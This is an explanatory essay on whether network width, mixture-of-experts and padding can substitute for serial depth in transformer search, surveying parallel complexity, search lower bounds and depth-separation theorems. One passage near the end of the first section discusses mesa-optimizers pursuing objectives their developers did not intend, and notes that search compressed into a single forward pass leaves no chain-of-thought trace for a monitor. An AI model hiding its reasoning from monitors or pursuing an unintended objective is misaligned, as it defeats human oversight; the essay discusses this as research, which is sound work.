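# Can network width and parallelism replace serial search steps?

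## Width, depth and search steps in a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Training adjusts the parameters, which are the numbers inside each layer, until the outputs become useful. A network's depth is the number of layers a signal passes through in order, and its width is how much each layer computes in parallel. A wide network can do many computations at once, but it still needs depth for computations that build on each other's results. A computation that needs an earlier result is called a serial step, and a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of these before producing its output.

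Search in chess programs and route planners combines parallel and serial work. A chess program can score a hundred candidate moves at once, but it cannot examine the position after the fifth move without knowing the position after the fourth. Width might therefore make up for some missing depth. How much depth it can replace, and how much extra width that would take, depends on how these networks work internally.

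### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as passing information through a shared channel, the residual stream, which does no processing of its own. Each token position has its own stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

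A layer is usually counted as two components, attention followed by a feedforward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that run in parallel. For each position i, a head computes weights A over that position and the earlier ones, then forms the weighted sum rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector computed from the stream at position j. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a larger set of numbers, its neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. Elhage and colleagues give four neurons per stream dimension as typical. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 such layers.

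After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and in a language model it yields one token.

### Larger vectors, more experts, more positions

The simplest way to widen a transformer is to lengthen its vectors, usually adding heads and neurons to match. Elhage and colleagues give a range from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Longer vectors leave room for more intermediate results at each position. A network can also hold more results than it has dimensions by storing several items as a sum of nearly independent directions, which researchers call superposition. This capacity matters for search because a layer can compare many candidate plans only if there is room to store them.

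Another way is to add experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, many alternative feedforward networks replace a layer's single MLP. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure such models, describes the standard arrangement, in which a router activates k of the n experts, commonly making a separate choice for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router. Adding experts therefore increases parameters much faster than computation. Mixtral 8x22B, a 2024 model from Mistral AI, has 8 experts per layer and uses 2 for each token, so only 39 billion of its 141 billion parameters are active at a time, according to *MoRE* (2026). The same paper notes a trend toward activating a smaller share of the experts and making each expert smaller. This kind of width gives each token no more arithmetic than before, but it gives the layer a larger stock of specialized functions,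 and different positions can use different ones at the same time.

The remaining form of width adds no parameters. A transformer runs the same layers at every token position, so a longer input means more computation per layer, even if the extra tokens are meaningless. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) study transformers whose input ends in filler symbols such as dots, which give the network extra places to compute in parallel. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) compares padding with looping, which means running the same layers repeatedly. Padding controls the width of the computation, and looping controls its depth.

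### Why extra positions do not lengthen the chain

In a standard transformer, a thousand extra positions do not allow a thousand extra steps, with each position carrying on from the one before. The grid below shows where each layer gets its input in a network with three layers and three token positions.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | stream after layer 2 at position 1 | streams after layer 2 at positions 1 and 2 | streams after layer 2 at positions 1 to 3 |
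| Layer 2 | stream after layer 1 at position 1 | streams after layer 1 at positions 1 and 2 | streams after layer 1 at positions 1 to 3 |
| Layer 1 | token 1 | tokens 1 and 2 | tokens 1 to 3 |

Every cell depends on the row beneath it, and no cell depends on another in its own row. Information can start at position 1 in layer 1, move to position 2 in layer 2 and position 3 in layer 3, or it can stay in one column. Either way, it passes through three layers. A thousand filler tokens would add a thousand columns and three thousand cells, but the longest route would still be three layers long.

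This rule holds for ordinary transformers, but some designs break it. In a looped transformer, the chain grows with the number of loops. A latent-reasoning model feeds its internal vectors back into the bottom layer, and the chain grows each time it does so. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (Baert, 2026) describes looped models in which early loops can draw on later loops at previous tokens, so extra positions also lengthen the chain.

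### Work and span

Computer science has a standard way to measure the amount of computation separately from the length of its longest chain of dependent instructions. *The Work-Span Cost Model* (Westrick, 2025), a set of university lecture notes, represents a computation as a graph in which each point is an instruction and each arrow is a dependency. The work is the number of points, and the span is the length of the longest path along the arrows.

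Adding eight numbers shows the difference between work and span. A program can add them in four pairs, add the four sums in two pairs, and then add the last two. The work is seven additions in total, and the span is three additions in sequence. For n numbers, the work grows in proportion to n, but the span grows only with the logarithm of n. If W is the work and S the span, P processors need at least W/P or S steps, whichever is larger. Once P exceeds W/S, adding more processors saves almost no time.

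The arithmetic inside a transformer layer consists mostly of large sums, which is why width hardly affects the span of a forward pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, used this to define a measure of the longest computation a system can run without passing through readable text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refined the definition and gave an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

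depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the length of the stream vectors and S now the number of tokens, with logarithms rounded up. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and an input of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 elementary steps. Doubling the vector length raises this to 86, and doubling the input length raises it to 83, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the total. The small increase from width comes from a taller tree of additions, which does not give the network another stage at which to use a result.

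### A search through a small maze

Search means generating candidate answers or plans, evaluating them against a criterion and selecting one. Suppose every room in a maze has three doors, each leading to a new room, and a walker has four moves to get as close to the exit as possible. The rooms behind the first three doors can be scored in parallel, because no score depends on another. But the rooms the second move could reach depend on where the first move led, so they can only be found after the first move is known.

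One procedure opens three doors, scores the three rooms, keeps the best and repeats from there. Another follows every route to the end and compares only the 81 final rooms. The totals below count each door opened, room scored and pair of scores compared as one operation.

| Procedure | Doors opened | Rooms scored | Comparisons | Work | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose after each move | 12 | 12 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
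| Follow every route | 120 | 81 | 80 | 281 | 12 |

Following every route takes almost nine times the work and has a span a quarter shorter. It is also more reliable, since a door that leads toward the exit at first may lead away from it later. The extra width means the walker no longer has to stop and choose between moves. But both procedures still require opening four doors in a row, and the work of following every route grows steeply with the number of moves. Ten moves lead to 59,049 final rooms, and twenty lead to about 3.5 billion.

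Span is a property of a procedure, however, and another procedure for the same problem may have a shorter span. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, by Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, illustrates this with balls bouncing in a box. For a single ball, a formula gives the position after ten seconds without following each bounce. With five balls, each collision depends on the collisions before it, and the paper argues that no amount of parallel computation shortens the chain. For a maze, the number of serial steps depends on what the network knows. If it saw the same maze in training, it may have stored the route. If it has a complete map, known parallel methods can shorten the chain of moves. If each room reveals its doors only on entry, the network has to enter the rooms in turn.

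Storing answers is the extreme case of width replacing depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a circuit of depth n can compute any function of n inputs by using a table that lists the right output for every possible input. The table's size grows exponentially with n, so they restrict their definition to circuits of polynomial size, whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters.

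### Getting more steps by writing

A language model can also gain serial steps by writing out its reasoning as tokens before it answers, which is called chain of thought (CoT). After each forward pass, the software appends the new token to the text, and that token enters at layer 1 on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) stress in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this is the only way information gets from later layers back to earlier ones in a standard transformer. In the maze, a model could write down the room it has reached, and the next pass would start from there. A 96-layer model that writes 100 tokens can in principle run a chain 9,600 layers long. But each token carries little information, only slightly more than 17 bits with the vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens in one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples.

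Writing out intermediate steps provably makes a transformer more powerful. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a constant-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain adds little power if its length grows with the logarithm of the input length, but makes the transformer more powerful on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length.

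Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can take up as many positions as written reasoning, but they are the same whatever the network has computed, so they carry no result back to the bottom layer. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes filler as wider parallel computation and written reasoning as deeper sequential computation, and notes that filler is the weaker of the two.

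### The question

Suppose a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot write anything before its answer, but can be given longer vectors, more experts and extra input positions. Which searches can it perform in a single forward pass, and how fast must its width grow as the search problem gets larger?

The main question is how much width is needed, because a network of unlimited width could replace any search with a lookup table. If the necessary width grows as the square or the cube of the problem's size, engineers may be able to build the network. If it grows exponentially, they cannot. Liu and colleagues argue that many problems in reasoning and decision-making require exponential width, but they acknowledge that the underlying theory rests on a conjecture that nearly every specialist believes and nobody has proved. Planning may be one of these problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues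 cite a 1987 result on Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions under uncertainty. The result implies, under such conjectures, that circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve the general planning problem. It concerns the hardest cases, so a network might still do well on the cases it encounters. Even a proof that some wide network could run a given search would not show that training would produce one.

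The question matters in practice because depth has changed little while models have grown. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown only slowly among models with public weights, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

Whether width can replace serial search matters particularly to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer in this sense. Training selects such a model for its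 results, so the objective inside it may differ from the one its developers used. In the paper's example, an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may later head for red things instead of doors. An agent that searches would pursue the wrong target competently. Whether limited depth keeps a network from running such a search is disputed, and the answer also affects oversight. A search too long for one forward pass has to go through the chain of thought, where a monitor might catch it, whereas a search that width has compressed into a single pass leaves no written trace.

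## Theory of parallel search: how many rounds extra processors save

In 1974 Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved how close a given number of processors can come to the limit that span sets. If a procedure has work W and span S, then P processors can finish it in

time ≤ S + (W − S)/P

which is slightly less than the span plus the work divided by the number of processors. The proof takes only a few lines. Sort the operations into S stages, so that each stage uses only the results of earlier ones. A stage with s operations then takes s/P steps, rounded up, and the rounding adds less than one step per stage. Brent ignores the time processors spend fetching data and exchanging results, so real machines do somewhat worse.

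In the four-move maze, the step-by-step procedure, which chooses after each move, can finish in its span of 16 steps with three processors. The exhaustive procedure, which follows every route and is run stage by stage, takes 17 steps with 27 processors and 14 with 41, and it needs 81 to reach its span of 12. With a modest amount of extra width, the exhaustive procedure would therefore be more thorough than the step-by-step one but not faster.

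### Probing a sorted list

We can calculate exactly how many rounds extra processors save when a program searches for a number's place among n sorted items. With one processor, the program compares the number with the middle item in each round and discards half the remaining items. With p processors, it compares the number with p evenly spaced items at once, which narrows the search to one of p + 1 intervals. So r rounds are enough when (p + 1)ʳ exceeds n.

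| Probes per round | Rounds for a million items | Probes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 31 | 4 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Snir (1985), in *On Parallel Searching*, showed that in the worst case, p probes per round can speed up a search by a factor of only about log₂(p + 1) compared with one probe per round. Wherever the program places its probes, at least one of the p + 1 gaps holds at least 1/(p + 1) of the remaining possibilities, and the answer may lie in that gap. With 1,000 probes, the speedup is about ten. Halving the number of rounds requires roughly squaring the number of probes.

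Even this gain depends on fast communication, because every processor must know which interval remains before it can choose its next probe. Snir proved that if two processors cannot read the same memory cell at once, the search needs on the order of log n − log p steps, so the gain almost disappears. This restriction does not apply to a transformer, since any number of later positions can attend to the same earlier position within one layer.

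A single processor has to check the items in an unsorted list one by one, so a thousand processors finish nearly a thousand times sooner. Extra processors save little time on a sorted list because a single processor can already search it so efficiently.

### Trying every plan at once

A planner that chooses among b actions at each of d steps has bᵈ possible plans. Because this number grows exponentially with d, extra width lets the planner search only slightly longer plans. A thousandfold increase in processors adds about ten steps if there are two choices at each step, and three if there are ten.

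In *Limits to Parallel Computation*, Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995) imagine a company whose typical order has about 2¹⁰⁰ possible designs. Checking them all at one per microsecond would take about 10¹⁶ years, but a good serial algorithm finds the best design in about a month. To match the serial algorithm by brute force, the company would need nearly 4 × 10¹⁷ processors.

Trying every plan still leaves d moves to simulate in order. A program can avoid this by guessing the whole sequence of situations a plan leads to, then checking every move at the same time, since each check needs only two neighboring situations. But Liu and colleagues point out that the expected number of guesses before one fits grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. If a process can be in any of ten states at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to check.

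### Joining paths in the middle

Path doubling needs far fewer computing resources if the program has a complete map and the number of possible situations is manageable. For a maze of n rooms, the program starts with a table that has a row and a column for every room. It writes a 1 where a door leads from the row's room to the column's room, or where the two rooms are the same. To find every pair of rooms within two moves of each other, it checks each pair (i, j) for a midpoint, a room k with a 1 at both (i, k) and (k, j). This is equivalent to squaring the table as a matrix, with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition.

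Squaring the new table joins two-move paths into four-move paths, and squaring again gives eight-move paths. After k squarings, the table covers all paths of up to 2ᵏ moves. To find the shortest path, the program stores path lengths instead of ones and keeps the smallest total over all midpoints.

For 1,000 rooms, ten squarings cover every route, since a route that never revisits a room has at most 999 moves. The table holds a million entries, and each squaring checks a billion combinations of start, midpoint and end. Combining the results for each pair takes a tree of ORs ten levels high, so the span is about 11 elementary operations per squaring, or 110 in total. A serial search that visits each room once and tries its three doors needs about 4,000 operations. Path doubling therefore does about 2.5 million times as much work to replace a chain of up to 999 moves with ten rounds. Transformers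 can run a version of path doubling, and some trained networks merge path segments in a similar way.

The method fails when there are too many states to list. A puzzle with 30 on-off switches has about a billion states, so its table would need about 10¹⁸ entries, and each extra switch would quadruple that number.

Brent used a related idea on arithmetic. An expression such as a + b(c + d(e + …)) looks like a chain in which each bracket has to wait for the one inside it. But Brent noticed that any expression E containing a smaller expression X can take the form

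E = (AX + B)/(CX + D)

where A, B, C and D do not depend on X. One group of processors can therefore compute these four numbers while another computes X, and each group can split its own task in the same way. By Brent's formula, 1,000 processors can evaluate any expression with 1,000 variables in about 50 steps, however deep the brackets go.

Both methods work on the second half of a chain before the first half is finished. To do this, a program needs a compact description of what the second half would do from every possible midpoint. Four numbers are enough for nested arithmetic, and n² entries for a maze of n rooms. For computations in general, the description may need an entry for every possible state of the computer's memory.

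### Storing the answers

A program can also run searches in advance and store the results. For the maze with 1,000 rooms, a table giving the best first door for every pair of current room and goal has a million entries. Filling it takes a thousand serial searches, one for each goal, or about four million operations in total. After that, choosing a move takes one look-up. The table is useless in a different maze, though, and its size grows with the number of pairs it covers.

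Greenlaw and colleagues describe a general version of this method. For a computation of T steps, a program first builds a table showing what each possible situation leads to after √T steps. It can then run the computation in about √T look-ups. The number of processors needed to build the table grows faster than 2 to the power √T. A computation of 10,000 steps would take about 100 look-ups, but 2¹⁰⁰ is already about 10³⁰.

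The costs below are for the maze with 1,000 rooms, three doors per room and a complete map.

| Method | Route of 20 moves | Route of 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Try every plan | 3.5 billion plans | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ plans |
| Double the paths | 5 squarings, 5 billion checks | 6 squarings, 6 billion checks |
| Look up the first move | 1 look-up, 1 million stored entries | 1 look-up, 1 million stored entries |
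| Visit rooms one at a time | at most about 4,000 operations | at most about 4,000 operations |

Trying every plan takes about as much work as path doubling at 20 moves, but about two billion times more at 40. The width a search needs therefore depends heavily on whether the program can exploit the fact that many plans pass through the same rooms.

### When the program has to ask

All of these shortcuts except brute force require a map. Optimization theory covers the case where a program has no map and can learn only by making queries. The task is to find the lowest point of an unknown function of d variables, to within an error of ε. The function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false valleys), but it may have sharp creases. For each point the program queries, it learns the function's height and slope there. It can query many points in one round, but it must choose them all before it sees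 any of that round's answers.

With one query per round, gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill, takes about 1/ε² rounds. No method does substantially better until the number of rounds reaches about d. In 1994 Arkadi Nemirovski asked what happens if each round can contain a very large number of queries, up to some fixed power of d. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, explain the construction Nemirovski used to answer this. Choose N random directions v₁ to v_N, all at right angles to each other, and keep them secret. The function to minimize is

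f(x) = maxᵢ (vᵢ · x − iγ)

where γ is a small number. To reach the bottom, the program has to move away from the center against all N directions at once, so it needs to know all of them.

In a space with many dimensions, a point chosen without knowledge of a direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to it. This holds for all the queries in a round together, even if there are d² or d³ of them. vᵢ · x is therefore close to zero for every undiscovered direction. The largest of these terms is the one with the smallest penalty iγ, which belongs to the lowest-numbered undiscovered direction. Even with this many queries, each round reveals at most one new direction, in numerical order.

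The argument works only while the penalties stay small compared with the depth of the valley, which is about 1/√N. With γ around 1/√d, that limits N to about the cube root of d. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, independently found a construction similar to Nemirovski's. They proved that, below about d^(1/3) rounds, an algorithm making such large batches of queries converges no faster than one making a single query per round. Their result uses Euclidean distance, while Nemirovski's used a different measure. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) extends bounds of this kind to further measures.

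Bubeck and colleagues raised the limit from d^(1/3) to about √d rounds by adding a second function that hides the secret directions from almost every query that isn't near the center. The limit can't go much higher, because a parallel method from 2012 beats gradient descent beyond √d rounds.

In a million dimensions, parallel queries help almost not at all during the first thousand rounds, but they help after that. For an error of 0.001, gradient descent takes about a million rounds. Bubeck and colleagues propose a method that takes about 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, but makes about 10¹⁶ queries in total. They conjecture that no method needs fewer rounds at this accuracy.

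These limits do not depend on any unproved conjecture, because the program lacks information that no amount of computation can supply. They apply to an agent in a maze whose rooms reveal their doors only on entry, but not to a network that learned the landscape during training or has the full problem in its input.

Some problems of this type do parallelize well. Balkanski and Singer compare their result with choosing a limited number of items whose benefits overlap, such as sites for sensors that cover some of the same ground. Until shortly before their paper, the best methods with guaranteed quality needed a number of rounds proportional to the number of items, n. Newer methods need only about log n rounds, so a million items take about twenty rounds instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

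### P-completeness

If a program is given the whole problem at the start, rearranging the work might still shorten the chain of serial steps. Complexity theory studies when this is possible using two classes of problems. P contains the problems that one processor can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input size n. NC contains those that can be solved in time bounded by a power of log n, using a number of processors bounded by a power of n. Sorting is in NC. With n² processors, a program can compare every pair of items at once, then count how many items are smaller than each one, which takes about log n steps. Finding a route on a complete map is also in NC, because path doubling can be used.

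The problems in P that seem hardest to parallelize are the P-complete ones. A problem in P is P-complete if fast parallel programs can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel solution to any P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P, and P would equal NC. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates from its inputs. Evaluating the gates one after another is easy. A fast parallel method that worked for every circuit would speed up every computation in P, because a circuit can simulate a computer with one row of gates for each time step.

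The argument of Liu and colleagues relies on the unproved conjecture that P and NC differ, and the evidence for it is indirect. Greenlaw and colleagues wrote in 1995 that they knew of no problem that had been proved inherently sequential. They believed the conjecture largely because the known methods achieve so little. The best general techniques cut a computation of T steps to about T/log T or √T steps, depending on the type of machine, and they need an exponential number of processors to do it.

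Whether a problem is P-complete also depends on exactly what output it requires. Depth-first search explores a maze by going from each room into an unvisited one and backing up at dead ends. Reif (1985), in *Depth-First Search is Inherently Sequential*, studied a P-complete version in which each room's doors have a fixed order, the search always takes the first door to an unvisited room, and the task is to find the order in which it visits the rooms. But *Parallel Complexity of Depth-First-Search and Maximal Path* (2025) also describes a version that accepts any valid depth-first order. Researchers reduced that version to a matching problem of a type that fast randomized parallel algorithms can solve.

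*Parallel Depth-First Search*, a paper from NVIDIA's research group, says it is misleading to call depth-first search inherently sequential without specifying the version. Even with a fixed order, the difficulty depends on the graph. *Fast Parallel Algorithms for All-Sources Lexicographic Search and Path-Algebra Problems* (Delatorre and Kruskal, 1995) shows that the ordered version is in NC for graphs whose one-way connections never form a loop. Another algorithm handles random graphs in about (log n)² steps with n processors.

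Reif's result shows that, unless P equals NC, a network of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth could not reproduce this particular search in every case. It does not show that planning a route is inherently serial, because a planner usually needs only a good route, not the exact order in which one particular procedure would have explored the maze.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues apply this theory to machine learning. They call a problem parallel if circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve it with polynomial width and a depth bounded by a power of log n. These are the same problems as those in NC. They call all other problems inherently serial. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that many important problems in reasoning, decision-making and the modeling of physical systems need more serial computation, not just more parallel computation.

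This definition of "parallel" is broad because it lets depth grow slowly with the input, whereas a transformer's depth is fixed. Constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates solve a smaller class of problems, TC0. Path doubling needs another round each time the longest route doubles, so a problem can be parallel by Liu and colleagues' definition and still need more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

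For decision-making, Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about an artificial game. The player sees two circuits, one complicated and the other a simple chain of k gates, chooses one, and then collects gates from it, one per turn. If every collected gate outputs 1, the reward is the depth of the deepest gate collected. Otherwise it is zero. The best first move therefore depends on the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1 in the complicated circuit. A 1988 result shows that even estimating this depth to within any fixed factor is P-complete.

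Suppose a fast parallel player always earned at least a fixed fraction of the best possible reward. Someone could run many copies of it at once, offering each a choice between the same complicated circuit and a chain of a different length (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). The length at which the player's choice switched would give the complicated circuit's approximate depth, and this would be a fast parallel solution to a P-complete problem. So if P and NC differ, every fast parallel player does arbitrarily badly in some version of the game. The same holds for a player that picks its moves using a value function, an estimate of the future reward from each position, if a fast parallel computation produces the estimate.

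The theorem is stronger than many hardness results because it covers approximate as well as perfect play. But Liu and colleagues built the game around a circuit problem, and the theorem does not establish how often ordinary planning tasks have the same structure. They conjecture that such tasks may be fairly common, since other problems, including linear programming, are also P-complete to approximate.

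They also acknowledge that a problem can be serial in general while a parallel method handles most cases that occur in practice, as with the fast algorithm for depth-first search on random graphs. Many applications can also accept an approximate answer, or an occasional very bad one. A planner might look only a few moves ahead and roughly estimate the rest, which shortens the chain of serial steps but makes the plan somewhat worse.

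Training offers another way around the theorem. A long serial learning process can find a good policy, which a network can then store in a form that takes few steps to run. The theorem does not rule out such a network, because it covers only parallel circuits that a simple procedure can construct quickly. The network is a compressed version of the look-up table, and it works only to the extent that new problems resemble those solved during training.

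The hypothesis is also less relevant to the hardest searches. For problems outside P, Liu and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be the total amount of computation, more than the length of the chain. Extra processors can divide that work, as they do with an unsorted list, but the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

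## Proofs about feedforward networks: when removing a layer multiplies the width

The P-completeness results depend on an unproved conjecture. For feedforward networks, which have no attention, mathematicians have proved without such a conjecture that a shallower network needs far more width to compute some functions that a small deep network can compute. Such theorems are called depth separations.

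Each neuron in these networks takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant, and usually applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the values from the last layer of neurons. Researchers call the layers of neurons hidden layers and usually count the output as one more layer, so a network of depth 3 has two hidden layers.

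### Folding an interval

The best-known separation uses a function of a single number. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, started from the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

T(x) = 2x for x up to ½, and 2(1 − x) for x from ½ to 1

For inputs between 0 and 1, two neurons compute it exactly, since T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½).

The tent map stretches the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length and folds it in half, so 0.3 and 0.7 both land on 0.6. The later layers then give both points the same output, so the graph of those layers appears twice, once forwards and once mirrored. Each application of the tent map doubles the number of straight pieces, so k applications give a sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces. A network with k hidden layers of two neurons each can compute this sawtooth.

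A shallow network has fewer chances to multiply its pieces. With one input, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off at a single point, so w neurons divide the line into at most w + 1 pieces. Within each piece, everything that reaches the second layer changes along a straight line. Each neuron in the second layer can therefore switch at most once per piece, and together they cut every piece into at most w + 1 smaller ones. After L hidden layers,

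number of pieces ≤ (w + 1)ᴸ

Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam proved in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that some networks reach this limit if every layer has at least three neurons. To match a sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces, a network needs a width of at least 2^(k/L) − 1. For k = 20, the sawtooth has about a million pieces.

| Hidden layers | Folds per layer | Minimum neurons per layer | Minimum neurons in total |
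|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,023 | 2,046 |
| 4 | 5 | 31 | 124 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

One more neuron per layer than this minimum is enough to build the sawtooth. A layer of w neurons can replace about log₂ w folds, so halving the number of layers roughly squares the width needed. The same tradeoff holds for parallel probes in a sorted list.

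Telgarsky showed that a network with too few straight pieces does not even come close to the right answer. The proof uses 2ᵏ evenly spaced points labeled alternately 0 and 1. A straight piece that passes over many of these points mislabels at least a third of them. When k = 20, any two-layer network with up to 181 neurons per layer mislabels at least a sixth of all the points.

Later results compare networks that both have many layers. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) describes a function that a network with 16,008 layers and 24,012 neurons can compute, but on which networks with at most 20 layers and about a million neurons have an average error of at least 1/64. *On the Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Holstermann, 2023) strengthened this result for functions of one input. A network with 100 layers of three neurons can compute a function on which every 10-layer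 network with fewer than 19,682 neurons per layer has an average error of at least 1/9. Holstermann also found that a deep, narrow network can reproduce any wide, shallow one with a size polynomial in the shallow network's width, but the exponent rises steeply with the number of inputs.

Deep networks can produce more pieces than shallow ones with the same number of neurons only when neurons outnumber inputs. Serra and colleagues found that with at least as many inputs as neurons, one wide layer can produce more pieces than the same neurons arranged in several layers.

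### Removing a single layer

The sawtooth comparisons remove many layers at once, but Eldan and Shamir (2015) proved in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* that removing just one, from depth 3 to depth 2, can greatly increase the required width. They used a function of d inputs whose value depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A depth-3 network with a width of order d^(19/4) can square each input in its first hidden layer, add up the squares, and convert the total to the right output in its second. A depth-2 network needs a width exponential in d to bring the average squared error below a fixed constant.

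The proof relies on the fact that each neuron in a depth-2 network responds to changes in only one direction. The function varies equally in all directions, and in a high-dimensional space, any feasible number of neurons covers only a tiny fraction of those directions. The result holds for nearly all common types of neuron and for weights of any size.

For ten years nobody could prove an exponential gap between any two fixed depths above 2. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, did so for every adjacent pair. For each k ≥ 2 there is a function with values between 0 and 1 that a network of depth k + 1 computes with a width of order d⁴. Any network of depth k has an average squared error of at least 1/24, unless its width exceeds

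2ᵈ / (2d(k − 1))

With 100 inputs and k = 10, the deeper network needs a width of 100 million times some unspecified constant, while the shallower one needs more than 7 × 10²⁶. Below that width, the shallower network can at best halve the error of 1/12 that comes from always answering ½. The gap only appears when there are enough inputs. With k = 10 and fewer than 29 inputs, the lower bound on the shallower network's width is smaller than d⁴.

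Safran builds the functions one layer at a time, starting with a tent-shaped function of one input. A network with no hidden layers can only compute a linear function, so its error on the tent is at least 1/12. The next function consists of 2ᵈ shrunken copies of the tent, placed in small cubes near the corners of a large d-dimensional cube. A network with one extra hidden layer can map all the small cubes onto a single full-sized cube and then process the copies together, much as the tent map folds an interval.

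A network without the extra layer must handle the copies separately. Each neuron in its first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat cut. Safran shifts the cubes slightly out of line so that no cut can pass through more than d of them. A layer of w neurons therefore cuts through at most wd of the 2ᵈ copies. On each of the others, it computes a linear function, which the next layer could have absorbed. There the network is effectively one layer shallower, and the function was already too hard for a network of that depth. Repeating the argument gives an error of at least (1/12)(1 − wd/2ᵈ)^(k−1) for a network of depth k.

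### A chain of multiplications

A theorem in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) comes closest of these separations to a chain of dependent steps. The network receives n bits and computes a product. The first bit determines whether to multiply by √2, the second whether to multiply by √3, and so on through the primes. For example, the bits 1, 0, 1 give √2 × √5 = √10. A deep network keeps a running product and updates it with two neurons per layer, so it needs n + 1 layers of constant width.

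The proof for shallower networks counts the paths from the inputs to the output. A network with r layers of width w has on the order of wʳ paths. For any given input, the output is the sum of fixed numbers, one for each path on which all the neurons are active. But the 2ⁿ possible products are independent, in the sense that none is a sum of fractions of the others, and N fixed numbers cannot produce more than N independent totals. The network therefore needs about 2ⁿ paths:

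wʳ = Ω(2ⁿ)

where Ω means "at least a constant times". For 100 multiplications and ignoring the constant, this requires a width of about 1,000 with ten layers and about a million with five. As with the sawtooth, the bound would let a layer of width w absorb about log₂ w steps. By this measure a layer with 32,768 neurons could replace 15 multiplications, although Krishnan and Mossel do not show that any network achieves this.

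The bound applies only if the output must be exact to infinitely many digits. A constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can compute the product to any polynomial number of binary digits by adding the logarithms of the factors and converting back. Adding n numbers can be done largely in parallel, so at the precision of a real computer the chain does not need n steps.

### Steep slopes and distant inputs

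The other separations at greater depths also depend on something extreme, such as a very steep slope. A sawtooth with 20 folds has a slope of about a million, so changing the input by one millionth can move the output from 0 to 1. Each fold needs the stretching that comes before it. If the tent is half as high, its output never exceeds ½, and the next tent is a straight line on that range, so it adds no fold. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that depth loses its advantage on the sawtooth if networks are measured by the size of their weights instead of the number of their neurons.

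These results also depend on the form of the input. Whether the output after k folds is above or below ½ depends only on whether binary digits k and k + 1 of x differ. A network that receives x as a single real number has to fold it repeatedly to reach those digits, but one that receives the digits separately, as a language model does with text, can compare the two in one hidden layer.

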